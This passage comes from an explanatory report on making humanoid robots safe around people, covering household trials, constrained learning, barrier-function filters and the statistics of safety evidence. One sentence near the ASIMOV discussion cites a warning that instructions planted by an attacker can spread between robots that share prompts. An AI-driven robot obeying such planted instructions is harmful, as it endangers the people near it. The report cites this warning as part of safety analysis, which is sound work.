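Only the owner has these controls, but other people are often in the room. A visitor doesn't have the app and may not know what blue ears mean. A babysitter or cleaner could ask the owner to end a session, but may not feel free to object in an employer's home. A young child can't consent. Parents can decide for their own child, within limits, but not for a visiting friend. An older child may understand the robot well enough to object but still have no control over it.

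1X could offer a guest setting that blocks remote sessions and discards recordings while visitors are present. Owners might forget to switch it on, so it would be safer for NEO to prompt them whenever it detects an unfamiliar person. Recognising strangers by their faces would create another privacy problem, but NEO could just count the people in the room instead.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

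Figure instead trains its policies first on video of people doing everyday things, then adds data for specific chores. Леви explains in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that contributors record themselves with a phone app or wearable cameras. More than 86,000 people take part each week, and the dataset, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. That is nearly a thousand times the robot experience that the 16 AgiBot machines gathered in their four hours.

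In household trials it reported in September 2026, Figure tested the resulting policy, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make beds. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), it had to put 13 to 15 toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each, and fold a towel within three minutes so that the corners met within an inch. Partial success earned no credit, and a run failed if a person intervened for safety reasons. For each chore, Figure used the same fixed version of the policy in every home.

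The robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluators did not know which policy they were scoring. The comparison version, which had the same chore data but no video training, completed about 9% (8.3% according to Леви). Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's results have had no independent peer review.

Figure calls the test "zero-shot", which can be misleading. As 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out, the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but it had already trained on all three chores in other places. The test therefore shows that the robot could do a known chore in an unknown home, not that it could learn a new chore by watching people.

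The result still weakens the argument that a robot has to learn in the home where it will work. Figure's previous policy, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it would operate. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched its single-site success rate across the 30 new homes with half as much adaptation data. If other companies can repeat this, 1X will find it harder to justify filming inside a customer's home to teach NEO to fold towels there.

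It is less clear that human video can replace robot data in general. Physical Intelligence found that its networks represented human and robot recordings in similar ways only after training on a large and varied set of robot data. With little or no such training, the networks represented the two separately, so what they learned from one would presumably transfer poorly to the other. Helix 2.5 was trained first on human video alone and later on task-specific data. Index may be large enough to overcome the problem, or three chores may be too few to reveal it. Comparisons by outside researchers on more tasks would help settle this.

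Video of people also leaves out much of what a safety engineer needs. It doesn't show how Figure's motors behave, how a robot falls when a joint fails, or whether its software would notice a child behind the sofa. It also doesn't show how people act around a humanoid, which they may find funny, frightening or boring. Helix 2.5 therefore weakens the case for having robots learn chores where they are deployed much more than it weakens the case for gathering safety evidence there.

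The 56% result still leaves a lot to learn, and Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News. In the 96-robot experiment, the robots' own practice removed most of the failures that remained after human correction, and the same might work for household chores. A company could do much of that practice in rented homes like Figure's, with employees present instead of a family. This would cost the company more than using customers' homes, but it would spare customers the risk.

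Human video still raises the question of consent in the homes where people record it. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company that owns more than 100,000 residential units, to help build its dataset. Someone who wears a camera while cooking has agreed to take part, but their children and dinner guests may not have.

### What a takeover doesn't record

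What the robots learn in these experiments depends on which runs count as good. In all of them, a good run is one that finishes the task, and in some it must also be quick. Suppose a robot passes its hand two centimetres from a child's eye on the way to the laundry basket and then folds the towel perfectly. In the 96-robot system, an operator following the task criteria would mark the run as a success, and the system would save it as an example to imitate. RECAP might label the movement as positive if it saved time.

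A supervisor's takeover gives some information about danger, but these methods don't separate it from information about skill. The supervisor may have stepped in because the fingers missed a corner or because the arm was heading for the child. RECAP labels both corrections as positive. In Learning while Deploying, the reward depends only on whether the run ends in success. If the supervisor moves the arm away from the child and then finishes the towel, the run gets the full reward, and some of the credit can go to the movements that made the takeover necessary. Figure counts a safety intervention as a failure, which is better, but its total of 183 failures doesn't distinguish such a run from one that leaves a corner of the towel two inches out.

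The number of takeovers is an unreliable measure of safety because it depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. It may fall because the policy has improved, or because a supervisor who has watched 300 uneventful runs has stopped paying close attention. A nervous new supervisor may take over ten times in an hour even though the robot would have stopped by itself every time.

Companies could make the recordings more useful by asking supervisors why they took over, and by storing the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest person. These details would distinguish takeovers to correct a bad fold from those that followed a near miss. They still wouldn't show how much harm the supervisor had prevented, because the takeover changed what happened next. If a supervisor stopped an arm moving towards a child, for example, the recording wouldn't show whether the arm would otherwise have stopped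 in time, brushed the child's sleeve or broken the child's nose.

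## Teaching a robot to behave safely around people

A robot can learn to fold towels by trial and error because a badly folded towel hurts nobody, but learning to avoid people's faces that way could injure someone. Supervisors' takeovers help, but recordings of them rarely show whether the robot was about to hurt anyone. Developers therefore need another way to tell dangerous movements from harmless ones, such as people pushing the robot, ratings of how comfortable people feel, collisions in simulation, or written rules that a language model applies.

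### Pushes, ratings and simulated collisions

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup too close to someone's face and the person pushes it away. An ordinary controller treats the push as a disturbance and returns to its planned path afterwards. Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the robot should learn from the push instead. Their robot plans its path by minimising a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as its height above the table or its closeness to a person. After a push, it compares the path it had planned with the path the push suggests, and adjusts the weights:

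θ_new = θ − a(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature values for a path, and the constant a sets how much a single push changes the weights. If closeness to the face scores 0.8 on the planned path and 0.5 on the path after the push, the weight on closeness rises by 0.3a. The robot then stays further from the face for the rest of the task without another push.

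Anyone can give this kind of correction, but the robot can only learn about features its engineers have listed, and it learns nothing until it is within a person's reach. Being this close is tolerable with a light arm on a table. A walking humanoid might fall when pushed, and a toddler may push it in play rather than to correct it.

People can rate a robot's behaviour without touching the robot. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) varied the top speed of a robot arm and the distance it kept from a person. They combined a low and a high value of each to create four behaviours, which people without expertise in robots rated on ten pairs of adjectives, such as "aggressive" and "gentle". The behaviour significantly affected how socially acceptable they found the robot. A developer could use such ratings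 to choose settings or train a policy.

People's ratings of how comfortable they feel near a robot are a poor measure of how dangerous it is. People may feel at ease beside a robot that has never fallen near them, and their ratings can't be used to detect that its cameras miss crouching workers. Ratings may also improve only because people get used to the robot. They are more useful for finding and removing movements that startle people, since a startled person may jump into danger.

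In simulation, a robot can collide with virtual people thousands of times and lose points each time. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safe exploration, which reduces unsafe actions while a robot is learning, from safe execution, which keeps it within its limits once it is working. Simulation makes exploration harmless but gives much less assurance about execution, because virtual people may not behave like real ones. *LEASH* (2026) describes a "Human-Presence Gap" in robots controlled by large general-purpose AI models. The robots worked smoothly in simulated scenes, but in similar real ones they struggled to combine the task with the needs of the people around them.

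### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmark

Some dangers depend on what an object is as well as how close it is. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of an earlier generation of its robot models, includes the rule that a knife should not point at a person. This rule can be written as a sentence but not as a distance limit. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that roboticists in 2009 thought they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into a robot, because nobody knew how to program a robot with rules in English. A language model can now compare a planned action with a rule written in English. The researchers generated lists of rules, or constitutions, and used software to amend them to improve answers on ASIMOV, a benchmark of safety questions.

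Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested commercial models on a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. They based its scenarios on American hospital reports, such as one about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and took the correct answers from human raters. The three leading models identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average, but the best score was 74% when the models had to judge how a particular action would change the risk. They also did worse at recognising danger in video. Each model was also given an image and a physical limit, such as a maximum lift of 20 kg, and had to point to objects the robot could handle. Even the best model broke the limit in 38.6% of cases.

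Those models are a year old, and newer ones probably do better. The pattern still matters because a robot has to apply its knowledge of danger to moving images and to its own actions.

It also has to do so in time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. The worker and humanoid in the earlier aisle example get about 2 m closer in that time. Smaller models respond faster and fit on a robot's own computer, but Jindal and colleagues found that they generally scored lower.

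Google DeepMind released the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests an AI agent that directs a robot by giving tasks to a separate movement policy. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the agent has to refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits and trigger a protective stop if a person comes too close or hardware fails. It also has to withhold tasks the policy is unlikely to complete and ask a person for help when an instruction is unclear.

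Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced the benchmark alongside the reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that this model halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. They compare safety scores in charts but don't mention how often the model failed to stop the robot. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in earlier models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

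A language model should therefore not be the only safeguard against a robot hitting someone. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a more sensible arrangement, in which the model reasons about what a situation means and separate low-level systems handle collision avoidance. Attackers are another reason for this separation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) warns that instructions planted by an attacker can spread between robots that share prompts.

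Speed matters much less if the model is used for teaching. After a shift, it could review the recordings and flag successful runs in which the robot's hand came too close to somebody's face, so that training doesn't treat those runs as good examples. Engineers would still need to check a sample of the labels, because the 2025 models often misjudged videos.

### A reward with a limit on harm

Training has to include all these signals. The evidence suggests that rewarding only task success can make a robot skilled without making it careful. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated runs against formal safety conditions. Policies that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. In RoboCasa, another set of simulated tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety condition.

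The simplest remedy is to subtract points for each collision, but then the developer has to choose a price. If it is too low, the robot will accept collisions to save time. If it is too high, the robot may hardly move. Constrained learning sets a limit on harm and lets the training process find the price:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected task reward of a policy π, J_C is its expected safety cost, and d is the limit. A common way to solve this is to give the policy the score

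J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where the multiplier λ is the price of harm. After each round of training, λ changes by η(J_C − d), where η is a step size, but it never falls below zero. Suppose the limit is 0.1 points of cost per hour, the policy currently causes 0.5, λ is 1 and η is 2. The multiplier rises to 1.8, so causing harm is more expensive in the next round. Once the cost falls below the limit, λ falls too, and the policy can give more weight to the task.

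SafeVLA (a 2025 training method, not the benchmark with a similar name) applies this to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. It starts with a policy that can already do household tasks in simulation and trains it further under safety limits. The paper reports far fewer safety violations with no loss of task success. The violations mostly involved furniture, fragile objects and dangerous equipment, so the result doesn't directly show that the method makes robots safer around people.

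A limit on expected cost can also allow rare, serious injuries, because it applies to an average. Suppose a light bump counts as 1 point and a broken bone as 100. One policy bumps into somebody once every 10 hours, and another never bumps into anyone but breaks a bone once every 1,000 hours. Both average 0.1 points per hour, so any limit that allows the first also allows the second. With the second policy, a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would break an average of ten bones a day. A 100-hour test of that policy would miss the problem about nine times in ten.

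Developers can set a separate, much lower limit for severe injuries. They can also limit the average number of points in the worst 1% of hours, which is 1 for the first policy and 10 for the second. A limit of 2 would rule out the second policy, which causes the broken bones. Both remedies need a good estimate of how often severe events happen, and developers lack one when those events are rare.

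The formula usually discounts later costs as well. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and 50 steps per second, a collision ten seconds from now counts for less than 1% of its full cost. This usually matters little when a robot is about to walk into someone, because the discounted cost grows as the collision gets closer. It is a weakness when the dangerous decision comes long before the injury, as when a robot leaves a pan handle sticking over the edge of a stove.

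### A humanoid trained to keep its distance

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, used constrained learning to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk around obstacles and people. The policy receives measurements from a laser scanner and the robot's joints, and sends commands to the motors. It learned entirely in simulation, starting with simple obstacle layouts and moving to harder ones. During training, the networks that scored its actions also received information the real robot would not have, including the exact distance and speed of the nearest obstacle in eight directions.

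The researchers set the limit to zero for three kinds of violation: coming within 0.8 m of an obstacle, bending a joint too far, and the robot's limbs hitting each other. A limit of zero avoids the averaging problem in principle, because even one violation exceeds it. However, their algorithm penalizes each violation by a fixed weight that engineers choose, instead of a multiplier that rises until the violations stop. If the weight is too low, the robot can still gain by breaking the limit.

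They also rewarded comfortable behaviour, based on earlier research on how people react to robots. The policy earned points for staying about 1.2 m from a person and for curving around obstacles, and lost points for approaching them fast or head-on. The distance reward falls on either side of 1.2 m, so a robot 3 m from somebody could gain points by moving closer. At 1.2 m, a humanoid of NEO's height could also fall onto the person, so a developer who wants to prevent this would need to reward a greater distance.

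The researchers compared three versions in simulation, with 30 trials in each setting. The first had only a penalty for being near obstacles. The second had explicit safety limits. The third, full version also had the comfort rewards and a cost function that accounts for the next step.

| Setting | Penalty only | Explicit limits | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-hanging obstacle | 20% | 90% | 83% |
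| Narrow passage | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Field of pillars | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving humanoids | 56% | 70% | 86% |

In a separate test on a 6 m course, the robot spent 1.7 seconds within 0.6 m of an obstacle with the penalty alone, 1.2 seconds with explicit limits and 0.8 seconds with the full version. Explicit limits helped, but even the full version broke them. The test was also more lenient than the training, which treated anything closer than 0.8 m as a violation.

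The last improvement could come from the comfort rewards or from the change to the cost. Wang and colleagues say at one point that the second version lacks only the comfort rewards, but elsewhere that it also has a simpler cost.

The real G1 humanoid walked through a cluttered laboratory without hitting anything and moved away when a person suddenly approached from behind. These demonstrations are useful, but the researchers do not report how many trials they ran or how many failed. In simulation, about one in seven runs among moving humanoids failed.

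### Filters that check every action

Training can make a dangerous action unlikely but can't rule it out. A safety filter checks each action while the robot is working and changes it as little as possible if it would lead to a forbidden state. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. The function is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter only allows actions for which

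dh/dt ≥ −αh

The quantity dh/dt is how fast h changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, far from the boundary, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all when h is zero. If the robot starts in a safe state and always satisfies the condition, it stays in safe states. When the policy proposes an action that breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it.

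For a robot walking straight towards a person, h could be the distance between them minus 1 m. If the person stands still, h falls at the robot's walking speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes v ≤ αh − 1.6. The table gives the highest speed the filter allows when α is 1 per second.

| Distance | h | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
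|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 2.6 m | 1.6 m | 1.6 m/s | Stop |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1.0 m/s | Back away at 0.6 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | Back away at 1.1 m/s |

A robot set to walk at 1 m/s toward a standing person can keep that speed until they are 2 m apart, then slows down smoothly and never gets closer than 1 m. This answers Nathan Bivans's complaint that safety layers halt a robot when slowing down would be enough. The robot can also satisfy the condition by stepping sideways, if that makes the distance shrink more slowly.

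The guarantee only holds if the robot can carry out the filter's commands. With α = 1, a robot walking at 1 m/s must slow down by 1 m/s every second, which a biped that stops within one extra step can just manage. With α = 2, it could keep walking at full speed until 1.5 m from the person, but would then have to brake twice as hard, which the wheeled robot in the earlier example can do. If a person keeps approaching, the robot may have to walk backwards at over 1 m/s, possibly into a wall. Like a separate safety controller, the filter can't protect someone the robot doesn't detect.

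People's future movements are uncertain even when the robot detects them perfectly. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, added a safety margin that depends on how hard a person is to predict. Their method for crowds works as follows:

1. A model trained on recordings of real pedestrians predicts where people will walk.
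2. In simulated encounters, the researchers compare the barrier condition calculated from these predictions with the one calculated from people's actual movements.
3. A statistical method called conformal risk control finds the smallest margin that keeps the average error beyond the margin below a chosen level, in this case 0.01.
4. A small neural network learns which margin fits which situation and adjusts it while the robot moves.

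They ran 100 simulated encounters in which a person walked towards the robot and passed it on either side, and 500 in crowds. They compared the adaptive margin with a fixed one and with an ordinary filter that ignores the uncertainty.

| Situation | Filter | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | No margin | 16% | 100% |
| One person | Fixed margin | 0% | 14% |
| One person | Adaptive margin | 2% | 78% |
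| Crowd | No margin | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Crowd | Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Crowd | Adaptive margin | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin gave the best balance by far, but the robot still hit someone in 3% of crossings, which is far too often for a shopping centre. The researchers aimed for a 99% probability of staying safe and acknowledge that the robot fell slightly short. Their guarantee also covers only one time step, a tenth of a second. If each of the 80 steps in an eight-second encounter had an independent 1% chance of a violation, more than half of encounters would contain at least one.

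The simulated robot steered like a small vehicle and couldn't fall over. A real humanoid can fall, and its body doesn't move exactly as predicted by the model used in the filter. SHIELD, developed at the California Institute of Technology and published in 2025, used recordings of a real G1 to learn how its movements differ from its commands. It then added a barrier filter to the robot's existing learned walking controller, and the G1 avoided obstacles indoors and outdoors. This is good evidence that a filter can work on a humanoid without retraining the controller, although avoiding obstacles is easier than avoiding people, who can change direction unexpectedly.

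Wang and colleagues penalised their G1 during training for actions that would break the barrier condition, but used no filter to check its actions afterwards. Omitting the filter makes the robot simpler but leaves the policy's remaining mistakes uncorrected. Training and filtering work well together, because a policy that has learned to keep its distance rarely needs the filter to correct it.

### Hazards without a simple formula

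Distance is easy to turn into a barrier function, but the danger from a pan of hot oil depends on how full the pan is, how far it tilts, how fast the robot moves and whether a child can reach the handle. Gonzales and colleagues note that barrier functions become harder to construct by hand as systems become more complex, which has led researchers to learn them from data. Developers can train a neural network on many states labelled safe or dangerous, or on recordings of experts who avoided the danger, to produce a suitable h that the filter uses as before.

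The filter's guarantee then depends on the network's accuracy. If the network gives a positive value to a dangerous state that it never encountered in training, the filter will let the robot continue. The most useful training examples are near the boundary, where something almost went wrong, but Zhang and colleagues point out that recordings of failures and near misses during physical contact are scarce.

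Physical contact creates another difficulty. When a robot helps someone stand up, its hand moves freely, then touches the person, then grips or slides. The forces change abruptly at each transition, and Zhang and colleagues explain that a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid there. The robot may need a different one for each kind of contact. Limiting the robot's position isn't enough, because a hand that tries to move one more centimetre into something stiff can press very hard.

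Stopping may also fail to remove the danger. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises filters that block unsafe actions because they struggle with household tasks where a harmless instruction leads to a dangerous situation. If a robot stops while oil is heating on the stove, the oil keeps getting hotter. The robot has to turn off the heat, so it needs some cooking skill to be safe in a kitchen.

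### Safety before skill

This complicates the proposal to make a robot safe near people before giving it harder tasks. The proposal is attractive because the robot would make its early mistakes while carrying nothing dangerous, and the causes would be easier to find.

Yielding at a doorway, slowing down near people and keeping a distance could carry over well to new tasks, because these habits depend mostly on where people are and are useful whether the robot carries towels or bins. The filter in the walking example does not depend on the task, so a company could keep it when it replaces the policy. This is better than relying on the policy to retain its habits, because retraining for a new task may damage them.

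Even these habits need adjusting to the robot's task. A robot carrying a heavy box takes longer to stop, and one holding a 20 cm knife has to stay at least 20 cm farther from people. Yielding can also be wrong, since a humanoid that is steadying a ladder should not step aside to let somebody pass.

Other safe behaviour depends on the task. If a child runs in while a robot is holding a pan of hot oil, the robot should put the pan down on a stable surface. Sitting down, as Digit 5 does when people come close, would bring the oil to the child's height. A robot handling a knife has to control where the blade points and offer the handle first. A robot lifting a person out of bed can't keep its distance, and letting go would be more dangerous than holding on. A policy that had learned to treat all contact as a violation would have to unlearn this before it could help with lifting.

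A robot taught safety with no real task may also learn to stand still, since that is the easiest way to avoid hitting people. With the fixed margin in Gonzales and colleagues' experiment, for example, the robot had no collisions when one person was present but reached its goal in only 14% of runs. So the early stage needs at least a simple task, such as carrying towels down a busy corridor, and a minimum success rate.

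The training experiments described here don't settle whether this order works better than teaching safety and skill together, because they didn't compare different orders. Wang and colleagues trained walking and avoidance at the same time. SafeVLA taught safety to a policy that already had the skill, which is the reverse of the proposal. Both improved safety, so a robot can evidently learn safety without learning it first.

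Researchers could test the proposal directly by training three copies of the same policy with equal amounts of simulated practice. One would learn to move among people before learning to carry hot pans, one would learn to carry the pans first, and one would learn both together. Researchers could then compare collisions and spills at the same rate of task success, including on a task none of the copies had practised, and repeat the experiment with a distance filter switched on. If the people-first copy were safer on the new task, that would support the proposal as a training method. If the filter removed most of the difference, the order of training would matter less than keeping the filter on throughout.

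## How much evidence the next stage needs

Training and filters can make a robot less likely to hurt somebody, but a company needs to know how likely an injury still is before it takes down a barrier. The most direct evidence is a period of work in which nothing dangerous happened, and the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how long the period was.

### The rule of three

Suppose a dangerous event happens at an average rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n hours without one is e^(−λn). Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives

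λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n.

Agility Robotics reports more than 65,000 operating hours for Digit 4. If a particular dangerous event never occurred in those hours, the upper bound on its rate is about 4.6 per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day could have as many as 168 such events a year. Figure 02's pilot at BMW lasted about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News. Even if the event never occurred during the pilot, the upper bound would be one per 417 hours.

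Agility has not said which events occurred during its robots' operating hours. Its fleet software tracks the mean time between incidents, so the company presumably has a figure, but it has published neither the figure nor its definition of an incident. *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* claims that long-term work in live production is proving that people and robots can work together safely. That claim is hard to accept, however many hours Digit 4 works, because barriers separate it from people.

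Showing that an event happens less than once in a million hours takes 3 million event-free hours, which 500 robots reach in 300 days. Safe robots can also fail this test. A robot with a true rate of exactly one event per million hours has only a 5% chance of passing, and a 90% chance requires a true rate of about one per 28 million hours. A company can allow a few events, but it then needs more hours.

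| Events in the record | Upper bound after 65,000 hours | Hours needed to show less than one per million | Time for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 per 100,000 hours | 3.0 million | 300 days |
| 1 | 7.3 per 100,000 hours | 4.7 million | 474 days |
| 2 | 9.7 per 100,000 hours | 6.3 million | 630 days |
| 3 | 11.9 per 100,000 hours | 7.8 million | 775 days |

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers. That would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Humanoids have the same problem. If the event requires a person nearby, the 500 robots have to work among people for most of a year to show that they are safe enough to do so. If the true rate were 4.6 per 100,000 hours, about 138 events would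 happen in that time.

The rule also assumes that conditions stay constant, that the software doesn't change, and that somebody records every event. Hours in one setting may not count in another. If a company with 500 robots releases a new policy every month and counts each version separately, it gets only 300,000 hours per version, which bounds the rate at one event per 100,000 hours. If staff report only half of the events, the company needs 6 million hours without a recorded event instead of 3 million.

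A performance level d (PL d) rating, which Automation World gives for the earlier Digit's safety functions, can't replace the 3 million hours. The upper limit of PL d is the same number as the one-in-a-million target, but it applies to failures of a safety function, not injuries. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because most such failures would hurt nobody, and a robot can fall on somebody with all its safety functions working.

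### Near misses and earlier warning signs

Counting near misses as well as injuries can shorten the wait. If one near miss in 100 ends in an injury, an injury rate below one per million hours corresponds to fewer than one near miss per 10,000 hours. Showing that takes 30,000 hours without a near miss. Fifty robots working 20 hours a day reach that total in a month.

The ratio of 100 to 1 is the weak point, because a company can't measure it directly until people get hurt, and it may change as the robot improves. Suppose a new policy stops the robot brushing past people's sleeves but doesn't fix a fault in its balance controller. Near misses may fall by 90% while serious injuries stay almost as likely as before.

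*Toward Machine Risk Perception* looks for signs that come before a near miss. Its 126 recorded events contained 241 such precursors, of which 29% concerned balance, 23% handling and 18% perception. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more precursors overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The paper turns them into a running estimate of the probability of an accident:

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m−b)))

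Here m is the number of different kinds of precursor in a recent time window, q is how often they occurred, and a, b and c are constants. With the paper's values of 1.6, 2 and 1.2, a slight slip of the foot gives a probability of 0.12. A sudden twist of the torso half a second later raises it to 0.46, and a sideways shift of the centre of mass, 1.12 seconds after the slip, raises it to 0.81. The robot then cancels its next step, spreads its arms and makes its joints resist movement more. This prevented the fall in a simulation, but the paper does not claim to have validated the method on a real robot.

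A robot could use this as a warning system, although the alarm would come late, only at the third sign. It is less useful as evidence for a gate, because the labellers counted a deviation only if a hazard followed, so the data don't show how many deviations end harmlessly. If a humanoid made three small deviations an hour and 12% of them led to an accident, it would have an accident about every three hours.

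A company could find the true proportion of slips that end in a fall by logging every slip in a workcell, including those that lead to nothing. Unlike the ratio of near misses to injuries, this proportion can be measured before anyone is at risk. It still wouldn't show how often a fall would hit someone once the panels are gone.

### What prior evidence can save

Before a new robot's first shift, engineers have analysed its design, tested its parts and perhaps operated an earlier model. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the operating record, but a full calculation needs a probability for every possible accident rate, and nobody can justify beliefs that detailed.

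Conservative Bayesian methods need only a partial statement of prior belief, such as an assessor's 90% confidence that the rate is at most one in 10 million hours. The calculation then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. Here, that means assuming the robot is either good, with a rate of exactly one in 10 million, or bad, with a rate just above the target of one in a million. Assuming a higher rate for the bad robot would be less cautious, because a higher rate would be detected sooner.

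Each clean hour favours the good robot slightly. After n of them, the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of e^((p−ε)n), where p is the target rate and ε is the good robot's rate. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so

n = ln(19/9)/(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) ≈ 830,000 hours

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in 10 million | Clean hours needed to be 95% confident of less than one in a million |
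|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

The saving is large, but it comes entirely from the prior confidence. At 50% the method needs slightly more hours than the rule of three, and at 95% it needs none because the assessor has assumed the conclusion. Justifying even the 90% by operation alone would take 23 million clean hours, so that figure has to rest on judgement about the design. Somebody who doesn't profit from selling the robot should make that judgement, and 90% would be hard to defend for a type of machine this new.

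### Simulation, failure search and dummies

Simulation can produce almost any number of hours of operation. A thousand simulated robots, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would complete 3 million hours of operation in 30 hours. Their record is only as reliable as the simulation of floors, motors and people, so developers have to check it against real trials. For example, they could send a robot towards a dummy 500 times, repeat the same approaches in simulation, and compare the stopping distances.

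If the simulator's results matched those of the 500 real trials, that would justify some trust in it for similar approaches. It wouldn't show that the simulator is right about a fall that happens once in a million hours, because the trials would almost certainly include no such fall. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding faults that engineers can then reproduce on a real robot than for showing that none are left.

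A long run also provides fewer independent pieces of evidence than it has time steps. Gonzales and colleagues point out that the usual guarantees of their statistical method assume the order of the data doesn't matter, whereas a robot's present state depends on its earlier states and actions. They use a version that reweights the data to account for this. For a safety gate, a simple precaution is to count whole encounters with people instead of individual time steps.

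Most random tests cover situations the robot handles easily. A program can instead search for failures by changing the simulation. It dims the light, makes a worker crouch behind a pallet or matches the worker's shirt to the shelves, and keeps the changes that bring the robot closer to a collision. Within a few hundred runs, it may find a failure that would occur once in 100,000 random tests.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, warns that a polished demonstration shows what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare, ambiguous situations that determine whether it is safe. He draws on Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in their systems for learning from such situations. The point about demonstrations is right, although iMerit has an interest in robot data.

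Finding 40 failures in a search doesn't show how often they would happen at work, and finding none may mean the search was poor. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need to know both how common each situation is and how often the robot fails in it. Suppose building cameras show that one encounter in 2,000 involves a crouching, half-hidden worker, and that the robot misses such a worker in 5% of staged trials. This cause alone would produce one miss in 40,000 encounters, or one every 2,000 hours if the robot meets 20 people an hour. Engineers can add up the rates from the causes they know, but the total leaves out situations nobody thought to test.

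Staged tests with dummies can supply figures like the 5%. The rule of three also applies to these tests, with trials in place of hours. If the robot detects a dummy in all of 3,000 approaches, the upper bound on its miss rate is one in 1,000. At 20 people an hour, that could still mean one miss every 50 hours. Showing a rate of no more than one miss per million hours would take 60 million approaches without a miss.

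Dummies are better for measuring stopping distances and impact forces, because every trial gives a useful number. They are poor substitutes for people when testing behaviour, because a dummy doesn't step in the same direction as the robot or try to catch it when it stumbles.

### Comparing policies from a few trials

Before a company asks whether a policy is safe enough, it often has to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. This takes far fewer trials, but still more than developers usually run. Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 household trials, a success rate p of 0.564. If the n trials were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval is

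p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.564 ± 0.047

or about 52% to 61%. The trials took place in only 30 homes, though, an average of 14 per home, and those in one home share the same floor, light and furniture. If results from the same home have a correlation of 0.1, the 420 trials are worth only about 180 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 49% and 64%. It also says nothing about homes unlike the ones that Figure rented.

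Other parts of the test were careful. According to Infobae, Figure set the scoring rules beforehand and didn't use the evaluation results to choose the version of the policy. A company that tests ten versions and reports the best score will usually overstate how good that version is, because its lead is partly luck.

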